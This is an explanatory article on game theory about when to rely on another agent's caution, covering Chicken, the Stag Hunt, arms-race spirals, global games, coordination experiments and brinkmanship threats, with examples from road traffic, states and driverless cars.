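# Relying on another agent's caution: how assumptions about a counterpart are made, tested and used

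## What it means to rely on another agent's caution

To rely on another agent's caution is to choose an action that will go badly unless that agent holds back. For example, a driver waiting at a side road sees a car approaching and pulls out, confident that the other driver will brake. She saves half a minute if he does, but the cars collide if he doesn't. Rival companies, armed states and AI agents that share a market or a road can face similar choices, and they often have to make them before they know what the other side will do.

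Some crashes happen because a driver wrongly assumes what someone else will do. Choi (2010), in *Crash Factors in Intersection-Related Crashes*, analysed a United States survey of crashes from 2005 to 2007 that recorded the immediate reason for the event that made each collision unavoidable. Investigators attributed that reason to a driver in an estimated 756,570 intersection crashes. The reason was a false assumption about someone else's action in 8.4% of these crashes, a misjudged gap or speed in 5.5%, and a failure to look properly in 44.1%. The survey covers only crashes, so it cannot show how many drivers made the same assumption and were right.

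The driver who may or may not brake is the counterpart, the other agent whose choice helps determine the outcome of one's own. Each side can hold back (wait or brake), which is the restrained option, or press (pull out or keep going), which is the dangerous or aggressive one.

### Predicting, attributing and relying

The woman at the side road predicts that the oncoming car will brake. She may also attribute a disposition to its driver, a lasting tendency that determines how likely he is to press ahead in each kind of situation. If she pulls out, she relies on him. Prediction, attribution and reliance usually occur together, but they don't have to. If the light has just turned red for the oncoming car, she can predict that it will stop without knowing anything about the driver. If she recognises her careful neighbour at the wheel, she can still doubt that he will manage to stop on ice. She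 can also be nearly sure that he will stop but wait anyway, in which case she isn't relying on him.

An agent can rely on another without being confident in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, the philosopher Richard Holton holds that relying on something means planning around the supposition that it will happen, which a person can do while doubting it. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, point out that people may say they distrust an AI system and still go by its output. People's actions are therefore a better guide to the risk they have taken on than what they say about a counterpart.

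Most philosophers take trust to be reliance plus something more, and many think the addition is the possibility of betrayal. Someone whose alarm clock fails to ring is disappointed but not betrayed. This distinction makes little difference to a driver pulling out at a junction, since the damage from a crash is the same either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's conditions for trust are more useful there, because they include both willingness and competence. The oncoming driver has to want to avoid a crash, but he also has to have seen the other car and have working brakes.

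Trust also differs from cooperative behaviour, but game-theoretic models often treat them as the same thing, which Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) criticise in *The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions*. They measure trust by how often an agent saves itself the effort of checking what its partner did. At the junction, for example, a driver who waits is cooperating without trusting anyone, while a driver who pulls out is trusting someone else to behave well without being very cooperative herself.

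Sometimes people rely on the caution of a whole fleet. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her* describes a Texas driver who goes out of turn at stop signs whenever the other car is a Waymo, a driverless taxi, because she is certain that it will stop. The story rests on one social-media video, so it illustrates the reasoning but tells us little about how many people drive this way. A software update can also make such a belief about the fleet wrong without any visible change to the cars. In WUKY's radio interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the presenter reports abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns by Waymo's cars, and attributes them to new programming that, according to the company, was meant to make the cars "confidently assertive".

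### What counts as reckless

A reckless agent here means one that is likely to press ahead when the expected harm, including harm to others, exceeds the gain. Expected harm must be calculated from the probabilities that a well-informed observer would give. If it were calculated from the agent's own beliefs, a driver who always assumes an empty road would never count as reckless.

Criminal law defines recklessness more narrowly. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, distinguishes four states of mind. Someone acts purposely when he consciously aims to cause the result, and knowingly when he is aware that the result is practically certain. He acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and negligently when he should have been aware of such a risk and was not. Courts need to distinguish the last two because, as *Definitions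 of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) explains, recklessness is often the least that a criminal offence requires, while harm done through negligence mostly goes to civil law. For the woman at the side road, a man who has seen her and does not care is about as dangerous as a man who never looks. The wider sense of recklessness covers both men, and it lets us call software reckless without first deciding whether it is "aware" of a risk.

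Ill will differs from recklessness. An ill-willed agent wants to cause harm and may be very careful about its own safety, whereas a reckless agent may wish everybody well. The two call for different treatment, because explaining how badly a collision would hurt may make a reckless counterpart more careful but shows a hostile one where to attack.

A single error does not make an agent reckless, since anyone can misread a traffic light once. An agent that misjudges gaps in traffic week after week does have a reckless disposition. The remedy depends on the cause, because better information can correct a false belief but will not change an agent that knows the odds and is indifferent to them.

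The last factor is tolerance of risk, or how an agent weighs a possible loss against a possible gain. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, imagine two people, Nate and Kate, who are choosing between a fashionable restaurant that takes no reservations and a mediocre one that does. Both value the first more than twice as highly as the second, and both put the chance of getting a table there at about 50%. Nate goes to the fashionable restaurant and Kate books the mediocre one. They differ only in their tolerance of risk. Nate isn't reckless, because his choice has the higher expected value and only his own evening is spoiled if it fails.

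The boundary is harder to accept at higher stakes. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1 with one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both are worth 4.5 on average, so by the definition above neither is reckless. But many people would call the second bet reckless if the loss fell on a bystander who had never agreed to it. Treating harm to others as one more term in a sum is a simplification, and it works least well in such cases.

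### The payoff table and the general rule

Game theorists describe such choices with a payoff table, which lists what each combination of choices is worth to one agent. If two agents have two options each, there are four combinations. The table below shows the agent's own payoffs, and the counterpart has a table of its own.

| | Counterpart holds back | Counterpart presses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent holds back | R | S |
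| Agent presses | T | P |

The letters come from the literature on the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they stand for reward, sucker, temptation and punishment (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1997). Most authors in that literature write "cooperate" for holding back and "defect" for pressing.

A best reply is the option that gives an agent the best outcome against a given choice by the counterpart. When each side's choice is a best reply to the other's, neither side can gain by changing only its own choice, and the pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium may be bad for everyone in it, and a game may have several equilibria.

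Often the agent does not know the counterpart's payoffs. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) gives the example of states facing a possible war, each with private information about its own strength and what fighting would cost it. The usual approach is to assume that the counterpart is one of several types, each with its own payoffs or rule of behaviour. Suppose that four in five oncoming drivers are attentive and brake 95% of the time, and that the rest are distracted and brake 30% of the time. An unknown driver then brakes with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.82. This is p, the probability the agent assigns to the counterpart holding back.

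The rule for choosing follows in two steps. Holding back pays R with probability p and S with probability 1 − p, so its average payoff is pR + (1 − p)S. Pressing pays pT + (1 − p)P on average. Holding back is therefore the better choice when

p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S).

R − T, on the left, is what the agent gains by holding back if the counterpart also holds back. P − S, on the right, is what it loses by holding back if the counterpart presses. Clifton calls P − S "fear" and T − R "greed".

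The rule assumes that p stays the same whichever option the agent picks. That is reasonable when both sides choose at the same time without seeing each other's choice, but less so at a junction, where seeing a car edge out may make the other driver brake. The rule also ranks options only by their average payoff, while most people are at least somewhat averse to risk, according to the evidence Clatterbuck and colleagues review.

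### Three games with different answers

How p affects the choice depends on the signs of the two differences, and those signs depend only on the order of the four payoffs.

| Game | Order of payoffs | R − T | P − S | Effect of a higher p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game (Stag Hunt) | R > T > P > S | positive | positive | favours holding back |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | negative | negative | favours pressing |
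| Prisoner's Dilemma, played once | T > R > P > S | negative | positive | none: pressing is always better |

If R exceeds T and S exceeds P, holding back is best whatever the counterpart does, and there is no dilemma to discuss.

Two neighbouring states that want nothing from each other are in an assurance game. Each does best if both armies stay in barracks and worst if only the other side mobilises. Clifton's numbers for the game are R = 3, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. R − T and P − S both equal 1, so holding back is the better choice if the neighbour is more likely than not to do the same. Both holding back is an equilibrium, but so is both pressing, so the two states can end up mobilised against each other although neither wanted it. Evidence that the neighbour is careful raises p, the probability that it will hold back, and so strengthens the case for restraint. An agent like Kate, who minds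 the worst outcome most, will want more of that evidence, because here the worst outcome comes from holding back alone.

In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. Clifton's payoffs are 1 for driving on while the other swerves (T), 0 if both swerve (R), −1 for swerving while the other drives on (S) and −10 for a crash (P). A driver's best reply is to drive on if the other will swerve, and to swerve if the other won't. In two of the equilibria one driver drives on and the other swerves, and the payoffs don't determine which. In a third, both choose at random and sometimes crash. With these payoffs, driving on is the better choice only if p, the probability that the other will swerve, is above 0.9. The surer an agent is of the other's caution, the stronger its reason to press. The woman in Austin is playing something close to Chicken against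 a type she thinks she knows. The Waymo's reputation for care gets it cut off, whereas in the assurance game such a reputation would lead a neighbour to show restraint.

The Prisoner's Dilemma takes its name from a story about two arrested accomplices. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. Since R − T is negative and P − S is positive, no value of p satisfies the rule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the argument requires each player to know only his own payoffs. Learning that the counterpart is careful therefore doesn't change which choice is better for him.

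This holds only under narrow conditions. The players must meet only once, since in repeated play one player's restraint can encourage the other's later. They must also have no third option. The encyclopedia describes a variant in which either player can stay out of the game for a payoff O, which lies between P and R. There p matters again, because the average payoff from pressing, pT + (1 − p)P, is below O if the counterpart seems likely enough to press. And the payoffs must already include everything the player cares about. An agent that minds the harm it does has a lower T, and if T falls below R, that agent is playing an assurance game rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma.

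### Less reckless than feared, or than oneself

Someone who calls a counterpart "less reckless" may mean that it is less reckless than they had feared, in which case p goes up and the rule applies with the new number. Or they may mean that it is less reckless than they are, which doesn't determine p. A driver who brakes for half the cars that pull out in front of him is more careful than one who brakes for a third of them, but relying on either to brake would be unsafe.

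Whether an agent is more cautious than its counterpart does matter, because what the counterpart believes about the agent affects how it acts. In Chicken, a careful driver who knows that the other seldom brakes has good reason to give way, so the more reckless driver tends to get the road. In the assurance game the effect is reversed. A careful state that thinks its neighbour is reckless has a low p of its own, and mobilising may be its best reply. The neighbour may expect the careful state to stay in barracks because it is the more cautious of the two, overlooking that a cautious state can mobilise out of fear.

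### The order of the decision

An agent has to begin with the payoffs, because the same news about a counterpart can favour restraint in one game and aggression in another. The payoffs determine which game it is in and how high p must be (in Chicken, how low) for holding back to be the better choice. Next, the agent can estimate p from the counterpart's record and, if the counterpart is an AI system that can be run beforehand, from tests. If the estimate is still too uncertain to act on, the agent can seek assurances that would raise p or alter the payoffs. Some estimates will be wrong, so it should also limit what it stands to lose. AI developers, who have to guess how much caution their rivals will show, face all these steps at once.

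## Deciding when both sides gain by holding back

In the assurance game between the two neighbouring states, peace might be worth 4 to each. A state that mobilises is safe whatever its neighbour does, but paying for the soldiers leaves it with 3. A state that stays in barracks while its neighbour mobilises is defenceless and gets 0. In the notation of the payoff table, R = 4, T = 3, P = 3 and S = 0. Rousseau's story of the Stag Hunt has the same structure. The hunters catch the stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one can leave and catch a hare alone.

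Holding back is worth 4 to the state if its neighbour stays peaceful and nothing otherwise. If the neighbour stays peaceful with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average. Mobilising is worth 3 for certain, so the state should hold back only if p is above 0.75. If it puts p at 0.7, it should mobilise, even though both states would be better off if neither did.

### What moves the critical belief

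The critical belief, p*, is the value of p at which the two options are equally good. Setting their average payoffs equal gives

p* = (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

Here the possible loss from holding back, P − S, is 3 and the possible gain, R − T, is 1, so p* is 3/4. The table shows what happens when one payoff changes by one point and the others stay the same.

| Change | Possible cause | p* |
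|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.75 |
| R rises from 4 to 5 | Peace brings more trade | 0.60 |
| T falls from 3 to 2 | Other countries punish a state that mobilises against a peaceful neighbour | 0.60 |
| S rises from 0 to 1 | Border defences limit the damage from a surprise | 0.67 |
| P falls from 3 to 2 | A stand-off between two mobilised armies becomes more costly | 0.67 |

Multiplying every payoff by a thousand doesn't change p*, because p* depends on the size of the possible loss relative to the possible gain. High stakes alone therefore don't require more confidence in the counterpart, as long as the agent cares only about its average payoff.

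Risk aversion raises the threshold. If a state values each outcome at the square root of its payoff, holding back is worth 2p and mobilising about 1.73, so p* rises to 0.87. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in learning algorithms that play a Stag Hunt. Making the algorithms averse to variable rewards, a standard way to make them more robust, raises the critical belief and makes cooperation harder to sustain.

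### Risk dominance

When an agent has no idea what its counterpart will do, it can use risk dominance, a criterion proposed by the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. According to lecture slides from MIT, an option in a symmetric game with two options is risk dominant if it is the best reply to a counterpart who is equally likely to choose either. Holding back is therefore risk dominant if p* is below one half, and pressing is if p* is above it. For the two states, p* is 0.75, so the risk-dominant outcome is that both mobilise, even though each would do better in the other equilibrium, which game theorists call payoff dominant.

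When the two sides have different payoffs, each has its own critical belief, p*. Mutual restraint is then risk dominant if the two critical beliefs add up to less than one. This version of the condition appears in *Global Games* (Oyama, 2024). A nervous state with a p* of 0.75 and a relaxed one with a p* of 0.2 just meet it, because the sum is 0.95. If the relaxed state's p* rises to 0.3, the sum is 1.05 and they no longer meet it.

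Agents should not always choose the risk-dominant option. A state with good evidence that p is 0.9 should hold back even though pressing is risk dominant. Risk dominance depends only on the game's payoffs, not on evidence about the particular counterpart.

### Several counterparts

A state may have five neighbours, any one of which could ruin it by mobilising. If holding back gives the state a payoff of 4 when all five neighbours hold back and 0 otherwise, it needs the probability that they all will to be above 0.75. If each neighbour independently holds back with probability q, the probability that all five do is q⁵, so q must exceed the fifth root of 0.75, or about 0.944. With ten neighbours, q must exceed about 0.972. Neighbours that are each 95% reliable are therefore reliable enough in a group of five (0.95⁵ is about 0.77) but not in a group of six (0.95⁶ is about 0.74).

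The q required depends heavily on whether the neighbours' choices are independent. Five machines that run the same software on the same inputs may all hold back or all press together. If so, relying on five is no riskier than relying on one, and 0.75 is enough. If the state doesn't know how its neighbours' choices are linked, it can still add up the individual chances of failure. Five chances of less than 5% add up to less than 25%, so a q above 0.95 is always enough.

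A little tolerance for defection helps more than a small improvement in everyone's reliability. If the state could survive one defector without loss, only four of the five would need to hold back, and a q of about 0.81 would be enough.

### The counterpart's doubts

The neighbour faces the same decision. If its payoffs are the same, it will keep its troops in barracks only if it is more than 75% sure that the first state will too. So even if the first state knows that the neighbour is peaceful, it also needs to know what the neighbour believes about it. That belief depends in turn on what the neighbour thinks the first state believes.

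Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show how far such doubts can spread. In their model, two states decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Each gets 0 if neither builds. Building has a cost, c, which can include political and moral reluctance as well as money. If only one state builds, it also gains an advantage, μ, and the other loses d. Each state knows its own cost but not the other's. A state whose cost is below μ builds whatever it expects the other to do.

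Suppose d is 10, μ is 0.4, and costs are evenly spread between 0 and 8. Then 5% of states have a cost below 0.4 and always build. If a state puts its chance of meeting such a builder at 5%, building avoids an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and brings an expected advantage of 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38. Building is therefore worth 0.88 to that state, so it builds if its cost is below 0.88, which is true of 11% of states.

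The chance of meeting a builder is therefore 11% rather than 5%. That makes building worth about 1.46, which is more than it costs 18% of states. Repeating the calculation raises the share to 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%. The most reluctant states, whose cost is 8, would have held back if they had put the chance of the other's restraint above 0.21, but they build because that chance has fallen to zero. The states reason through all these steps before any of them has built anything. If only one state in a thousand always builds (μ = 0.008), the reasoning takes about 25 steps, but every state still ends up building.

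Baliga and Sjöström prove that this outcome is the only equilibrium under certain conditions. The two costs must be independent draws from one continuous distribution, which both states know. Every state must prefer building to being caught without weapons, so even the highest cost must be below d. And the distribution must satisfy what they call the multiplier condition,

F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible cost c,

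where F(c) is the share of states whose cost is c or less. In words, if every state with a lower cost than yours builds, your expected loss from staying unarmed must be at least as large as your own cost. An even spread of costs always meets the condition. If it fails and μ is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which some states hold back.

It fails when few states are only slightly less aggressive than those that always build. Suppose 5% of states still have costs below 0.4, but all the others have costs between 4 and 8. Building is still worth 0.88 to a state that fears only the 5%, but no other state has a cost that low, so the chain stops at the first step. Both examples have the same share of states that always build, but only the first has moderately nervous states between them and the rest.

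The chain also cannot form if one side's preferences are common knowledge, meaning that both sides know them, know that the other knows them, and so on. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, an arms race requires both sides to be uncertain about each other's preferences, and even cheap talk can sometimes reduce that uncertainty. In a related model by the economist Thomas Schelling, a faulty warning system makes each side fear that the other will attack because of a false alarm. Baliga and Sjöström point out that talk cannot solve this problem, because neither side's intentions are in question.

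The political scientist Robert Jervis described the wider problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Steps that make one state safer often make its neighbours less safe, so they arm too. Jervis argued that the danger depends on whether others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, and on whether attacking is easier than defending. A fortress cannot cross a border, so building one should alarm nobody, but tanks can either defend a border or cross it, so a neighbour who sees them arriving learns little about their owner's intentions. The dilemma is worst when offensive and defensive weapons look alike and the side that strikes first has the advantage.

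A large first-strike advantage can turn the game into a Prisoner's Dilemma by raising T, the payoff from pressing against a counterpart that holds back, above R, the payoff when both hold back. So Baliga and Sjöström limit their results to cases where the temptation to move first is small.

Jervis blamed the spiral partly on irrationality, since states that understood it could avoid it. But in Baliga and Sjöström's model, both states reason correctly and would prefer that neither build weapons, and both still build them. This result depends on each state following a long chain of reasoning and expecting the other to do the same.

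### Slight doubts about the payoffs

In the arms-race model, the two sides may have very different costs. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) reaches a similar result when both sides face almost the same payoffs and know them almost exactly. In a global game, chance picks the payoffs from a range of possible games, and each player sees them with a small private error.

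In a common teaching example, pressing always yields 0, while holding back yields θ if the counterpart also holds back and θ − 1 if it presses. Whatever the counterpart does, holding back is better if θ is above 1, and pressing is better if θ is below 0. If θ is between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both press, and the critical belief p* is 1 − θ. The two states from the start of this section both have a critical belief of 0.75, which rescaling their payoffs doesn't change, so they correspond to a θ of 0.25.

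Now suppose that each player sees only a private estimate of θ, which may be slightly too high or too low. Before seeing it, neither player has any reason to expect one value of θ rather than another. The argument then has four steps.

1. A player whose estimate is below 0 presses, because holding back would lose on average even if the counterpart were certain to hold back.
2. A player whose estimate is exactly 0 thinks it equally likely that the counterpart's estimate is lower or higher. There is thus at least a 50% chance that the counterpart presses, and holding back would pay at most 0 − 0.5. This player presses too, and so does one whose estimate is slightly above 0.
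3. The boundary has now moved up, and the same reasoning applies at the new one. If everyone below an estimate k presses, a player who sees k gets at most k − 0.5 from holding back. As long as k is below 0.5, that is a loss, and the boundary keeps moving.
4. The same argument works downwards from 1. A player who sees 1 knows that the counterpart holds back with a probability of at least 50%, so holding back pays at least 0.5. This boundary moves down until it also reaches 0.5.

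Players therefore hold back if their estimate is above 0.5 and press if it is below. A θ of 0.5 corresponds to a p* of 0.5, so they choose the risk-dominant option. Van Damme and Carlsson prove this for two-player games with two options as the error shrinks towards zero. Both states in the example would mobilise even if they knew that θ was within a thousandth of 0.25. The threshold is one half because a player at the boundary is nearly certain of the payoffs but cannot tell whether the counterpart's estimate is a little higher or lower than its own.

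The arms race in the earlier example doesn't follow this rule. Two states that both have a cost of 7 would each hold back if they thought p was above about 0.31, so mutual restraint is risk dominant between them. But they still build, because each fears the whole range of states it might be facing.

The global-games result also depends on what information the players share. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2007) lists the objection that public information, such as market prices, gives everyone a common point of reference and can bring back several equilibria. A satellite photograph might do the same for two governments if each knows the other has seen it. Pauzner and his co-authors showed that a single outcome still survives with more players or more options, but which one may depend on the exact form of the errors in the players' information. An agent that doesn't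 know what form its counterpart's errors take may be unable to predict the outcome.

### What people do in experiments

The best-known test of coordination with many counterparts is by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. In each round, every player in a group chose an effort level from 1 to 7. A player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort (the design is described in Crawford (1991), *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*). Players earned $1.30 each if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents each if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 while another chose 1 earned only 10 cents. The players, students at Texas A&M University, could not talk to one another, and they learned the group's lowest effort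 after each round.

High effort is the equivalent of holding back here, since it pays only if everybody does it. For a player choosing between 7 and 1, the critical belief is the required chance that nobody else in the group will choose 1. It equals the cost of a unit of effort divided by the payoff from a unit of group effort, or 10/20 = 0.5. In a group of 16, the player has 15 counterparts, and if they choose independently, each must choose 7 with a probability of about 0.955 to meet that requirement.

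In groups of 14 to 16, the first choices were widely scattered, but within ten rounds 72% of the players had reached the lowest effort level. The experimenters then made effort free, which lowers the critical belief to zero. 84% chose the highest level at once, and 96% had reached it by the fifth round. When the cost returned, making it risky again to rely on the others, 84% fell to the lowest level within five rounds, even though the players had just seen one another choose the highest level almost unanimously.

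The collapse is striking, but Fatas, Neugebauer and Perote (2004) note that the conclusion rests on only seven independent groups. Later work supports the importance of group size and cost. In ten-round games of the same kind, Di Girolamo (2015) found that groups of three coordinated better than groups of six. Myung and Romero (2013) found that a higher cost of effort led to lower effort, as a higher critical belief would suggest. Average earnings mostly fell as the cost rose, but went up again when it was very high, because groups gave up on coordinating sooner and wasted fewer rounds.

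Behaviour departs most clearly from risk dominance in players' first choices. Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Iriberri (2008), in *Comparing Models of Strategic Thinking*, compared several theories with players' initial decisions in these games and related ones, and found that the payoff-dominant equilibrium fitted better than the risk-dominant one. Many people seem to begin by hoping for the best outcome, then aim lower with experience. This doesn't refute the global-games argument, which depends on players making private errors about the payoffs, because these players all had the same exact payoff table. Harrison, in *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes*, describes the experimental support for that argument as strong and cites two studies.

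Under a simple learning rule, one bad meeting can stop a trusting agent from cooperating. In the model in *Interpersonal trust* (Meylahn, den Boer and Mandjes, 2024), agents meet in random pairs and cooperate when their belief that others will cooperate is at or above the critical level. After each meeting, they move that belief part of the way towards what they just saw. With the payoffs from the start of this section, the critical level is 0.75. Suppose an agent starts with a belief of 0.80 and moves it one tenth of the way each time. If one counterpart presses, the belief falls to 0.72, so the agent presses at its next meeting. If that next counterpart holds back, the belief rises only to 0.748, and the agent presses again. The agent returns to cooperating only after a second counterpart holds back, and by then it has given two others a reason to lower their own beliefs.

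Meylahn and colleagues prove that such a population always ends up with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting. In their simulations, the outcome in a large population mostly depends on the payoffs, though chance can decide it in a small one. The algorithms that Ganguly and colleagues study are similarly fragile, because an agent treats its partner's random experiments as a change of intent and stops cooperating. Direct tests are needed to establish whether language models behave like this.

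People also differ in how they form their beliefs. In *A hierarchy of mindreading strategies in joint action participation*, Landes, Howe and Kashima (2021) ran four studies in which 962 participants played two-person games. The participants could use a partner's signal, the payoffs and information about the partner's reliability. Some did not try to infer the partner's intentions from any of these, some took the signal at face value, and some weighed it against the payoffs or the partner's reliability. An agent that expects its counterpart to work through every step of a formal argument may therefore be wrong about whether the counterpart will hold back.

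People who know the odds may still refuse a risk when another person decides the outcome, even though they would accept it if chance decided. In *Trust, Risk and Betrayal* (2004), Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser offered participants a choice between a sure 10 points and a gamble that paid 15 if it went well and 8 if it went badly. The gamble has the higher average payoff if the chance of success is above 2/7, or about 0.29. In one version, another participant decided the outcome and earned 22 by betraying the first player or 15 by not doing so. In other versions, chance decided. Participants stated the lowest probability of success at which they would take the gamble, and they required a higher probability when a person could betray them.

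This reluctance is called betrayal aversion, and one way to include it in the calculation is to lower S. If being let down by a person feels one point worse than the same loss from bad luck, S falls from 0 to −1 in the states' game and the critical belief rises from 0.75 to 0.80. The effect may be a different size in an assurance game, because a frightened neighbour who mobilises gives up the outcome it likes best, whereas the second player in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game profits by betraying the first.

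## Deciding when one side gains from the other's caution

Two lorries approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The drivers are playing Chicken, with the same payoffs as before. Each gets 0 if both stop and −10 if they collide. If only one crosses, that driver gets 1 and the one who waits gets −1.

Stopping has an expected payoff of −(1 − p) and driving on has an expected payoff of p − 10(1 − p), so driving on is better when p exceeds 0.9. If the payoff from a collision is −100 instead of −10, p has to exceed 0.99. A larger payoff for crossing first lowers the threshold. If that payoff is 2 and a collision is still −10, p has to exceed only about 0.82.

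A driver can lose far more by overestimating the other driver's caution than by underestimating it. With the original payoffs, driving on is worth 10p − 9 more than stopping, where p is the probability that the other driver stops. Stopping when the other driver is certain to stop therefore gives up 1, while driving on when the other stops only half the time loses an average of 4 compared with stopping.

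### When each side expects the other to stop

Suppose each driver has heard that the other stops at 95% of such meetings. Each calculates that driving on has an expected value of 0.45 and stopping has an expected value of −0.05, so both drive on and collide. Both can believe that the other is less reckless, even though at most one of them can be right.

The 95% figure may have been accurate until then, but it stops being a good guide once the other driver has a reason to expect this one to stop. Suppose there is a chance c that he has drawn the same conclusion and will certainly drive on, and that otherwise he stops 95% of the time. The probability p that he stops is then 0.95(1 − c), which falls below 0.9 once c is more than about 5%. A driver known to be careful should therefore hesitate to drive on when the other driver is also careful.

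Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, simulated Chicken with these payoffs. One kind of agent works out the counterpart's best reply to each of its own options, then picks the option that leads to the better result for itself. Because the best reply to pressing is to hold back, this agent presses. When two such agents met, both pressed and kept crashing. The rule would suit an agent whose counterpart sees its move before choosing, but these agents moved at the same time. The rule did well against agents that learned by trial and error, because they gave way. Waldner and colleagues meant it to represent a well-informed person, though real people would presumably change course after a few crashes.

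If each driver thinks the other is reckless, both stop and avoid a collision. In the assurance game, by contrast, mutual suspicion can start an arms race.

In the equilibrium where both drivers choose at random, each drives on 10% of the time. They collide in 1% of meetings, and each loses an average of 0.1 per meeting. If a traffic light gives each driver the right of way half the time and both obey it, they never collide and each averages 0. The light works because both drivers see the same signal and know which of them has to stop.

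### Critical risk

Sometimes a counterpart threatens to do something harmful unless it gets its way. In December 1958 a New York newspaper reported that a woman had obtained $3,420 from a bank teller by handing him a note that threatened to throw acid in his face. Daniel Ellsberg used the case in a March 1959 lecture to show how threats work. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), the victim can comply or resist. If the victim resists, the threatener can accept the refusal or punish it.

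Ellsberg's critical risk is the chance of punishment at which complying and resisting are equally bad for the victim. Casselman, in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, illustrates it with a harm of 20 for complying, 100 for resisting and being punished, and 0 for resisting and getting away with it. The expected harm of resisting is 100 multiplied by the chance of punishment, so the critical risk is 1/5. A bank teller facing a woman who threatens to throw acid at him should therefore pay if he thinks the chance that she will throw it when he refuses is greater than 1/5.

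At the bridge, a driver may face another driver who says he won't stop. Giving way loses 1. Driving on gains 1 if the threat is a bluff and loses 10 if it isn't, so if the risk of collision is r, the expected payoff from driving on is 1 − 11r. This is better than giving way only when r is below 2/11, or about 0.18.

This is higher than the 10% chance of a collision that the driver could accept in the original game. There, he might have lost nothing by stopping, because the other driver might have stopped too. Against an opponent who will take the crossing if he can, the driver always loses 1 by stopping, so he has more reason to risk a collision.

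Ellsberg observed that threats tend to be implausible because carrying them out also hurts the person who makes them. A threatener can try to seem more likely to carry out the threat, or can ask for less. If Casselman's victim lost 10 instead of 20 by complying, the critical risk would fall to 1/10, and a less believable threat would be enough. In his lectures, Ellsberg also considered real or pretended madness as a way to make a threat convincing.

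### Threats that leave something to chance

Few people would believe a government that threatened to start a nuclear war over a minor dispute, because the war would destroy it too. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed a more believable threat, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance." The government takes a step that might lead to war without anyone deciding to start one. For example, it sends warships into a crowded strait, where a nervous captain could open fire.

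Schelling (1959) explains in *Randomization of threats and promises* that players in games of pure conflict, where one side's gain is the other's loss, randomise so that an adversary can't anticipate their moves. In a threat, chance instead scales down a punishment that would otherwise be too terrible to be believable. At the bridge, a risk of collision slightly above 2/11 is enough to make the other driver give way, so nobody has to threaten a certain crash.

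A contributor to RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5*, a discussion among scholars of international security, points out that nuclear brinkmanship assumes a strong possibility of inadvertent war. Pauly and McDermott, who study the psychology of brinkmanship, argue that some risk remains even if leaders keep control of the final decision, which might seem to remove the danger, because emotion makes that decision hard to predict. A frightened or humiliated leader may choose something he would have rejected a week earlier.

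### A crisis with unknown resolve

In a brinkmanship contest, a side's resolve, or critical risk, is the largest risk of disaster it will run rather than give way. The other side usually has to guess it. In the political scientist Robert Powell's models of such contests, states take turns raising the risk until one backs down or disaster strikes. A single-round version shows how uncertainty can cause a war.

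State A can challenge state B over an island that B holds, or leave things as they are, which is worth 0 to both. Winning the dispute is worth 1 and backing down is worth −1. War is worth −10 to B. For A, war is worth −10 if A is cautious and −4 if A is resolute, so A's critical risk is 2/11 if it is cautious and 2/5 if it is resolute. B knows that 30% of states in A's position are resolute but can't tell which kind it faces.

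If A challenges B and B resists, A must either back down or press on. Pressing on carries a 20% risk of accidental war. If no war breaks out, B gives way, since it now knows that A is resolute. Working backwards from A's last decision is easiest.

1. For a cautious A, pressing on is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2, so it prefers to back down and take −1. For a resolute A, pressing on is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0, so it presses on.
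2. B therefore gets 1 if it resists a cautious A. If it resists a resolute A, it gets 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × (−1) = −2.8. Giving way is worth −1, so B should resist if it puts the chance that A is resolute below about 53%.
3. If cautious states never made challenges, B would take every challenger to be resolute and give way, so a cautious state would gain by bluffing. If all of them bluffed, only 30% of challengers would be resolute, and B would resist. In equilibrium, cautious states bluff about 39% of the time, which makes 53% of challengers resolute, and B resists half of all challenges.
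4. War requires a resolute A, resistance from B and bad luck. The probability is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.03, or 3%.

If B knew whether A was resolute or cautious, there would be no war. B would give way to a resolute A, and a cautious A would never challenge B. War happens because B sometimes resists a resolute A in the hope that it is bluffing.

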